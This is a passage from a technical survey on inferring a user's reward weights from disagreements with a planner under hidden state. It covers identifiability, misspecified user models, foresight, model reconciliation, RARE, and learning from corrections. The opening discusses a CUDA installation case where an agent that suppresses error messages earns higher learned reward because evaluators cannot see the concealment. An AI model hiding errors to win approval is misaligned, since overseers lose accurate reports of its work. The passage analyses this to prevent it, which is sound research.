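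A learner that knows the person's beliefs can do better but may still face ambiguity. Unlimited comparisons determine Ḡ for every log, up to a constant. Two sets of returns are therefore indistinguishable if rewards for individual states could produce their difference, and that difference has the same average under the person's beliefs whichever log the person sees. Lang and colleagues write the remaining ambiguity as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** is the table of the person's beliefs and **Γ** adds up state rewards along each path. The comparisons determine the returns, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero.

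The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the comparisons determine only the average reward of the two cases. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, rewards of 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for open success fit the comparisons as well as the true rewards of 10 and 10. Under these false rewards, hiding errors is worth 8 and the open attempt is worth −1.5.

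In a second example, the returns are recoverable even though some outcomes look the same to the person. An agent installs Python and may then try to install another package, NumPy. A successful NumPy installation produces no message, so the person can't tell it from no attempt. But other logs, such as those with a visible failure, contain enough information about the individual states to calculate the return from no attempt. The average for the silent log then gives the return from a silent success.

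Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person, in two settings each. The standard learner chose a suboptimal plan in all four cases, while the learner that knew the person's beliefs chose the best plan in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because the comparisons left some ambiguity in that case too. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the returns.

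In practice, nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible path. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what people expect of the features that affect the reward.

This approach suits disagreements with a planner because the analyst already works with feature expectations. If the analyst knows how much of each feature the user expects from each plan, and can measure differences in value from choice frequencies, each kind of choice gives one equation in the weights. As in the example with one and two sounds, the weights are identifiable once there are as many independent equations as unknown weights.

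Users who object to a plan in advance are also less exposed to concealment than people who judge a log afterwards. Lang and colleagues show that a person who knows the policy and the true dynamics, and reasons correctly, values the policy correctly on average even without seeing the outcome. A dispatcher who understands both assignments comes close to meeting these conditions, but one who rates the software afterwards from fault reports does not, especially since those reports miss 10% of faults.

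### Errors in the learner's model of the world

The learner may also be the one who lacks information. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a test in which a robot had to bring food to a person's mouth, using a reward that the learner inferred from comparisons. The resulting policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the learner had information about the food, but only 4.0% of the time when it did not. The learned reward put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and some on an irrelevant joint angle, so the robot moved the spoon close and spilled the food. The dispatcher in the earlier example, who spares a tired repairer, could mislead the repair software in the same way.

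Zolnouri and Cayci analyse a less drastic problem, in which the learner has the right features but slightly wrong values for T and O. Their results also concern comparisons. They assume that:

- there are finitely many states, actions and observations, and the learner knows the initial belief, which gives every state some probability;
- T and O have a log-linear form, meaning that each probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum, and the learner's estimates are close to the truth;
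- the reward is a weighted sum of bounded features;
- people's comparisons are independent and follow the Boltzmann rule, using beliefs calculated with the true T and O;
- the state and the observations satisfy (1 − κ_T)(4 − 3κ_O) < 1.

In the last condition, κ_T measures how much the possible next states overlap for the two most different starting states, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. κ_O measures the same thing for observations. If κ_T is 0.8 and κ_O is 0.3, the left side is 0.62 and the condition holds. It can't hold if κ_T is zero, so it fails for the tiger problem, and also for the repair problem if an unrepaired mechanical fault can't turn into an electrical one.

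The error then spreads in three stages. First, each belief update adds a new error from the inaccurate model, while the mixing of states shrinks the errors from earlier updates. If α is the left side of the condition, the expected belief error is at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error from a single update, or 2.6 times that bound when α = 0.62.

Second, the features are averages over the belief, so errors in the belief change each trajectory's feature totals. The possible change grows with the length of the trajectory and the largest feature value.

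Third, the learner fits weights to these inaccurate totals. For N comparisons, d features and a small average belief error ε, the error in the weights is at most roughly

C₁ √(d/N) + C₂ √ε

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem. The first term is sampling error. The second combines the effect of the belief errors with the effect of a stabilising term whose size depends on ε, and more comparisons do not remove it. Once N reaches the order of 1/ε, the two terms are of similar size and further comparisons improve the bound very little. Halving the second term requires reducing the belief error to a quarter.

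Zolnouri and Cayci point out that this is an upper bound, so the real error may be smaller. But a lasting bias is possible. For the analyst who thought the sounds were 75% accurate, the estimated tiger weight settled at 0.56 instead of 1. A firm with inaccurate fault probabilities may therefore benefit more from recording how often the reports turn out to be right than from collecting more objections.

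The bound also assumes that people's own beliefs are correct, so it doesn't cover the people in Lang and colleagues' examples or users who misjudge how reliable the sounds are. With a planner, both kinds of error can occur at once, and they could partly cancel, for example if the user and the analyst both underestimate the same sensor's reliability.

### Errors in the model of the user

Skalse and Abate's 2024 framework also covers false assumptions about how people choose. If the user's behaviour follows M_true but the learner assumes M_assumed, the learner looks for a reward R̂ that satisfies

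M_assumed(R̂) = M_true(R)

An assumed model of the user is robust to a mistake if every reward R̂ that fits the user's behavior under that model is close enough to the true reward R. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are robust to some mistakes, but even a small error in the discount γ or the transition probabilities can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

Long delays are one reason a mistake about the discount factor γ can cause a large error in the estimated weights. Suppose a user is just willing to give up 1 point now for a benefit 50 steps later. If γ is 0.99, the benefit must be worth 1.65 points to them when it arrives, but if γ is 0.95, it must be worth 13. The error is smaller when consequences come sooner. In the repair problem, a fault penalty comes within three steps, so the same mistake about γ would change its estimated size by only about 13%.

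People may not discount by a fixed γ. According to much research on behaviour, they are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, a person who discounts this way buys a membership because buying it and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once they are a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A learner that assumed a fixed γ could explain this only by inferring that the person likes buying memberships, or at least doesn't mind the cost. Skalse and Abate also prove that, for users who discount in any way other than by a fixed γ, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the learner knows the right discount function.

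### Users who look a varying distance ahead

Planning only a few steps ahead is another departure from a fixed γ. A user with the planner's weights who considers only the next step would walk away from a new pair of doors, because listening loses a point and has no immediate benefit. If the planner would listen twice and then open a door or walk away, an analyst who assumed full foresight would infer that the user minds listening at least 2.5 times as much as the planner does. In the earlier example with two disagreements, walking away at the start was part of the evidence that the user hated waiting.

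Shaping can also change what such users choose. Someone who looks one step ahead would refuse to buy the gym membership at its true reward of −1 but would buy it at the shaped reward of 9, because the leftover term γʰΦ(s_h) is part of the sum they are trying to maximise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) leaves shaping out of the learned reward for this reason.

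Kim, Jeong and colleagues' method learns from actions in tasks where the state is visible. It fits one reward together with several planners. Each planner adds up this reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. A separate network then learns how much each planner should count in each situation. The researchers applied the method to 52 people in a simulated pedestrian crossing and 47 in a highway driving task. They held back 8 of 40 street maps and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios for testing.

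| Task | Standard method's accuracy | Accuracy with varying foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Highway driving | 62.9% | 71.8% |

Accuracy is the share of people's actions that matched the model's top prediction. Two measures of planning depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, which suggests that the method measures something about the people and doesn't just fit their actions more flexibly.

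The learned reward was consistent with the standard method's. In these two tasks, the assumption of full foresight seems to have harmed the predictions more than the reward estimate. But nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so both estimates could contain the same error. An analyst studying disagreements should at least check whether the planner's advantage depends on consequences many steps away. If it does, the user may not have looked that far ahead.

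### Users who are still learning

A new dispatcher's early choices may reflect inexperience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives theoretical results on inferring preferences from the actions of two kinds of learning user. The user receives a reward after every action, but the analyst sees only the states and actions.

The first kind of user is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed policy goes to zero over time. When there is only one state, an analyst who always guesses that the user's latest action is the best one has a total shortfall at most 1 greater than the user's. But no method can guarantee finding the reward itself, because for any method there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time. For example, if a user has settled on watching thrillers, the analyst can learn that they like thrillers best, but not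 how much they dislike everything else.

The second kind of user learns the true rewards but keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule. This user keeps trying every option, so the analyst can eventually infer the differences in reward from how often each is chosen. The analyst has to know β and fix the rewards' total. The analyst may also be able to predict this user's choice probabilities at a comparable rate, but this is still a conjecture.

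A user who keeps making mistakes can reveal more about their weights than one who learns to act perfectly. The same applies to disagreements with a planner. If an experienced user always makes the same choice, that choice bounds the weights, while occasional lapses help measure how close the alternatives are. Early objections should count for less than later ones, but a dispatcher who rarely finds out what the other assignment would have achieved may not learn as these results assume.

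### Assuming less about the user

Learning the model of the user along with the reward does not solve these problems in general. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner biased towards simple explanations can't avoid degenerate answers when it has only one record of behaviour. For example, a user who always maximises the reward R behaves exactly like one who always minimises −R.

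Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a detailed model of mistakes. The analyst states only the largest amount, ε, by which each person's policy might fall short of the best one. The learner keeps every reward that is consistent with these limits. Their method uses complete records of actions in MDPs, but the idea also works for a single disagreement, where the condition becomes

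w · (μ_user − μ_planner) ≥ −ε

After the user opens the door at a belief of 0.85, the original inequality requires w_T to be at most 0.178 if the other weights match the planner's and the follow-up plan is fixed. Allowing a shortfall of 5 points raises this limit to 0.57. Allowing 10.475 points or more makes the planner's weights feasible, so the disagreement no longer shows that the user's weights differ from them.

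Each new record can only shrink the set of feasible rewards, and the true reward stays in the set as long as the stated limits are correct. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct cases in which their method gets arbitrarily close to a reward that makes the truly best policy optimal, while standard maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error. But the analyst still has to choose ε on the same scale as the rewards, and a single mistake can rule out the user's true weights if the limit is too low.

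## Using the estimate: explain, ask again or change the planner

When the user opens the right-hand door after one sound, the weights closest to the planner's that explain this choice include w_T = 0.178. A designer can have the planner tell the user that it weights the tiger more than five times as heavily as they seem to. The designer can also have it ask another question, since other weights explain the choice equally well, or change its tiger weight to 0.178 so that it recommends what this user would do.

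The estimate is the same in all three cases, but the choice between explaining the plan and adopting the user's weights depends on whose weights the designer treats as correct. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) assumes that the robot has the complete and correct reward function, so a person who acts differently must be missing part of it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) assumes that only the person knows the correct weights, so if someone pushes a robot off its path, the robot must have the wrong ones. A designer can't tell from the disagreement alone which assumption is right.

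The answer may also vary from one weight to another. If the penalty of 250 at site 1 is a fine written into a contract, a dispatcher who counts it at only 70% of that amount is wrong about a fact, and the software should display a correction. If it is the firm's guess at the cost of an angry customer, the dispatcher's figure may be more accurate than the software's. If it reflects how the firm wants to treat its customers, a manager should probably make the decision.

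### Correcting the user's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, note that the best plan in the planner's model can look wrong in the user's. A model consists of the starting state, the goals, and each action's cost, effects and preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible). Model reconciliation keeps the plan and corrects the user's model, rather than switching to a plan that makes sense to the user but performs worse.

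Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. To deliver a block, it plans to pick the block up, tuck, move and put the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger sees no reason to tuck. A single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the user's own best plan the same as the robot's.

Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the user's model. A search program finds it by starting from the user's model and trying corrections from the planner's model until the plan becomes optimal. The plan can still look wrong later, when the user learns more about the planner's model. For example, a user who learns that moving also requires crouching, but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the robot's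 body, will expect the plan to fail. A monotonic explanation prevents this by including enough corrections that nothing else in the planner's model could make the plan look wrong. Here it would add that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still uses essentially this definition of an explanation. The definition also covers reward weights, because the model includes costs and goals. Kraske and colleagues borrowed the term for their repair example. But Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner already knows the user's model, while an analyst with one action discrepancy has to infer it. They also assume that each action's outcome is certain and that the user plans as well as the computer does.

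Like the closest weights, the smallest correction may not be unique. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points this out for corrections and cites evidence that users value some equivalent ones more than others.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into a constraint on the planning problem, so the software doesn't have to guess the user's reasons. If the dispatcher asks why repairer 1 isn't going to site 2, the software can plan again with repairer 1 sent there and show the consequences. At the two doors, it would show that opening now carries a 15% chance of meeting the tiger, compared with 2.25% under the planner's plan. A user who thought the chance was 1% would see that the disagreement is about how reliable the sounds are, not how bad it would be to meet the tiger.

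### Finding the missing reward

Tabrez and colleagues infer the user's model from behaviour. Their framework, Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), divides the reward into components, each of which the person either knows about or doesn't. In one example, a grid has a reward of 10 in one corner and 100 in another. Someone who heads for the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100. The method works as follows:

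1. For every combination of known and unknown components, calculate the best policy. With n components there are 2ⁿ combinations.
2. Watch the person act, and calculate how probable their actions are under each policy.
3. Use these probabilities to update a belief about which components the person knows. This belief is part of a POMDP whose actions include explanations as well as physical moves, so the robot interrupts only when the expected benefit is worth it.
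4. To decide what to say, simulate where the person's present policy leads. Repeat the simulation with each missing component added, and choose the component that raises the true reward most.
5. Tell the person which action will lead to failure, and which component of the reward explains why.

The published formula for step 3 needs a correction. It takes the exponential of each probability before comparing them, which removes nearly all the difference between them. If the person's actions have probability 0.01 under one policy and 0.0001 under another, the formula gives the policies 50.2% and 49.8%. Dividing each probability by their total would give 99% and 1%.

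In the two-door problem, RARE would consider eight combinations, because it assumes that each of the three weights is either correct or zero. Opening the door at a belief of 0.85 is the single best action in only one of them, where the user knows about the gold and the penalty for listening but not about the tiger. RARE can therefore settle a question that the inequality left open, but only because of its assumption, which would lead it to tell a user with w_T = 0.15 about a penalty they already knew about.

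Tabrez and colleagues tested the framework with 26 people, who each played a version of Sudoku with a robot arm. Each pair had to fill a 6 × 6 grid with coloured blocks so that no row repeated a colour and no two touching blocks matched, even diagonally. The person and the robot each filled the half nearest to them, working towards the middle, where the two halves had to fit together. After picking a block, the person solved a multiplication problem before placing it, which gave the robot time to object.

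The robot knew every solution. When a block would make the puzzle impossible, it warned ten participants that they were about to fail. It gave another ten the same warning and also told them which rule they would break. The remaining six made no mistakes that called for a warning.

Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning made the puzzle unsolvable, compared with two of the ten who also heard the reason. The researchers hadn't predicted this result, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. One person who heard only the warning and ignored it wrote, "I did not believe it as it did not give details". People who heard reasons also rated the robot as more helpful. They didn't rate it as significantly more intelligent than people who heard only warnings did, and ratings of its sociability didn't differ significantly.

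This is good evidence that reasons help people accept a correct warning, but weaker evidence that RARE finds the missing part of someone's reward. The participants had learned the rules and solved short test puzzles before the game, so their mistakes were probably failures to look ahead, which RARE assumes don't happen. The study also doesn't show what happens when the robot is wrong, in which case a convincing reason might do more harm than a bare warning.

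### Explanations for different kinds of user

RARE can detect a reward the person has missed but not one they have imagined. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) covers both cases by learning which misunderstandings tend to go together. In one of its examples, some supervisors of a rescue robot wrongly think that refuelling is a waste and that puddles can break the robot.

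Observers receive various facts about the task, then mark each step of the robot's route as expected or unexpected. The system groups observers who need the same facts into types. For a new user, it treats the user's type as the hidden state of a POMDP and updates its belief about that type whenever the user marks a step. It can also withhold a fact to see whether the user is puzzled without it.

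In a study with 40 people, half received explanations chosen this way, and the other half received explanations intended to satisfy every type of user at once.

| Average result | Same for all types | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. However, the researchers created the misunderstandings themselves by giving each participant a task description with errors that matched one of five types. The system had already learned all five types, but a dispatcher with an unusual reason for objecting may not fit any of them.

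### Changing the planner

In learning from corrections, the planner's proposal is the baseline and the user's change to it is the evidence. Bajcsy and colleagues published an influential version for robot arms in 2017, and Losey and colleagues give a fuller derivation. Suppose an arm is carrying coffee too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. Most robots would give way and then return to the original path. This one does the following:

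1. It bends its planned path smoothly around the push, and treats the result as the path the person wants.
2. It adds up the features along both paths.
3. It changes its weights by the rule w ← w + α (μ_user − μ_planner), where α is a step size.
4. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

If the new path is closer to the table, closeness gains weight, and the arm stays low after the person lets go. For a single correction, the rule gives the weights that maximise

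w · (μ_user − μ_planner) − ‖w − w_planner‖² / 2α

The first term rewards weights that favour the user's path, and the second penalises distance from the planner's weights. The closest-weights estimate balances the same two aims but stops where the two actions tie. This rule doesn't stop there, so the step size α matters. In the tiger problem, with multipliers and the planner's fixed plan, μ_user − μ_planner is (1, 1.275, −12.75). If α is 0.01, each objection lowers the tiger weight by about 0.13, and the planner starts opening the door after seven objections. If α is 0.1, one objection lowers the weight to −0.28, so meeting the tiger then adds to the planner's reward.

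Another risk is that the robot learns from changes the person didn't intend. Someone who pushes the arm down may also tilt the cup, and the robot would then learn to tilt it. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues describe a version that changes only the weight of the feature the person most likely meant to correct, which in practice is the feature whose total changed most. At the two doors, this version would change only the tiger weight, as the L1 estimate does, and it depends on the units in the same way.

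In simulations, the basic rule did almost as well as a slower and more complete solution. In a study with a real robot arm, people were able to teach the arm during the task and preferred it to one that didn't learn. Losey and colleagues describe the problem as a POMDP, but the robot can observe its own position exactly, and only the person's weights are hidden.

### When people object, and what else they could change

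The timing of an objection may also be informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald's *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. When the researchers knew only where a person first took hold of the arm and which way they pushed, timing improved estimates of the position the person intended. The improvement disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. Timing also did not help once they knew where the person let go, because people usually let go very close to the hole.

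In the same data, a model that used seven features of the robot's movement predicted interventions better than the usual Boltzmann model, which used only the movement's efficiency. Someone may therefore interrupt because a movement looks strange, even if it will succeed.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 of these corrections into two kinds of comparison. One assumes that the person's movement is better than the one it replaced, and the other that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until the person stepped in. The first kind was better for finding the intended goal, while the second was better for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. Replacing the neural network with a weighted sum of features made the estimates of the goal much worse, so other methods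 that assume such a sum may have the same problem. The researchers haven't yet used the learned values to change a robot's behaviour.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's movement fixed and let the user rearrange the scene until the movement is acceptable. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop, and none of the models they tested could learn from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. From edits that moved the laptop instead, one model learned nearly the right pattern. Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves, so nobody knows yet how ordinary users would make them.

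A planner with a hidden state could use the same idea by keeping its recommendation fixed and varying the belief. It might ask how sure the user would have to be before opening the door became better than listening again. If the user says 80%, and their other weights match the planner's, then w_T is 0.129, whereas their original choice showed only that it was at most 0.178. Asking this way also makes the belief explicit, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it.

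### Choosing the next question

A good question is one that the remaining candidates would answer differently. The usual measure is information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term is high when the analyst can't predict the answer, and the second is low when the answer would be predictable given any one candidate.

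Suppose that, after the first disagreement, the analyst considers three types of user equally likely: one with a low tiger penalty (w_T = 0.178), one who badly wants the gold (w_G = 9.22) and one who hates listening (w_L = 11.48). Suppose also that the planner's follow-up plans are again fixed and that the user accepts the belief stated in the question.

| Question | Low tiger penalty | Wants gold | Hates listening | Gain without mistakes | Gain if β = 0.2 |
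|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 0.85, open or listen again? | Tie | Tie | Tie | 0 | 0 |
| At 0.85, open or walk away? | Open | Open | Walk away | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| At 0.6, open or walk away? | Walk away | Open | Walk away | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| At 0.5, listen twice or walk away? | Listen | Listen | Walk away | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Repeating the original question would not help the analyst tell which of the three users this is. The other questions are equally good if users never make mistakes. If they do, the last question is best, because the three possible users have stronger preferences about it overall and so are less likely to answer wrongly by mistake.

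Two studies from 2026 combine this kind of question with an explanation of why the robot is asking. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu try to tell whether a person doesn't care about a feature or just wasn't paying attention to it. If someone demonstrates how to carry a cup and passes a laptop at a different distance each time, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for relevant features that vary more than they would if the person had been paying attention. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

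Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. The reward got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its current behaviour instead. These figures are fractions of the range of possible scores, so the effects are small. The improvement also depended on treating the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the named feature. When the researchers treated the demonstrations this way in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

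*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, replaced the demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to and discards what it learned about the neglected ones, so the questions with the highest information gain are mostly about the neglected features. In simulations, this improved the result by an average of 13% after five questions. In a study with another twelve people, both the change to the robot's starting beliefs and an explanation of what to focus on improved the learned reward.

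However, telling people what to focus on can make their answers less informative. In simulations with one neglected feature, the results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant also wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature. In both studies with people, the researchers made sure the robot named the right feature. A wrong diagnosis would have led to the wrong questions.

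### When the weights are not the cause

In all these studies with people, participants could see the state of the task, whether that was the Sudoku board, the rescue robot's route, or the arm and the objects around it. People looking at the same board seldom disagree about where the blocks are, so the results may not carry over to tasks with a hidden state.

Suppose the user at the two doors has the planner's weights but has heard three sounds from the left, while the planner has heard one. The user is 99.5% sure that the tiger is on the left and opens the right door. If the planner tells them that they care too little about the tiger, it is wrong. If they give in and listen again, they lose about 2 points by their own weights. A user who overrates the accuracy of the sounds would get the same message, although their mistake is about the sounds.

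Adopting the inferred weights would do more damage. If the planner can listen any number of times, w_T has to fall to 0.041 to explain the user's choice. A planner with a weight just below that would open a door after a single sound in every new episode. Scored with the weights that the user and the original planner actually share, it would lose an average of 7.5 points per episode, whereas the original planner gained about 5.2.

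A planning error can cause similar harm. If the software's recommendation in the repair example was a mistake, lowering the weight on site 1 would make that recommendation look right, but the software would then neglect site 1 in every later dispatch.

Researchers tend to attribute a person's poor choices to the cause their method is designed to correct. Tabrez and colleagues attribute them to the person's reward function, and contrast their work with that of Reddy and colleagues, who attribute them to a mistaken model of the dynamics and adjust the person's controls without telling them. A designer who doesn't know the cause should include both as possible causes. Model reconciliation already allows this, since the model includes the starting state and the effects of actions as well as the costs. For a POMDP, however, the corrections would have to include probabilities as well as facts.

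Wang and colleagues describe another safeguard, proposed by Bobu and colleagues, which gives a correction less influence when the robot's current hypotheses explain it badly. This would help with the user who opened the door at a belief of 0.85 but asked for another sound at 0.97, since no sensible weights explain both choices. It wouldn't help with the user who had heard three sounds, because a low tiger weight explains that user's choice very well, despite being the wrong explanation.

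The user can often supply the missing information if the system lets them. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the user to reject an explanation and argue for a change to the planner's model instead. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature matters at all before asking for demonstrations of it. When the state is hidden, the planner could first ask the user what they have seen and how sure they are. Asking first is safer because an unnecessary question wastes only a minute, while a wrong explanation misleads one person and wrong weights affect every later recommendation.

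Before adopting new weights, the planner can also show the user how its behavior would change. Here, it would open a door after one sound and meet the tiger in 15% of episodes. If the user objects to that too, their weights were probably not the reason for the first disagreement.
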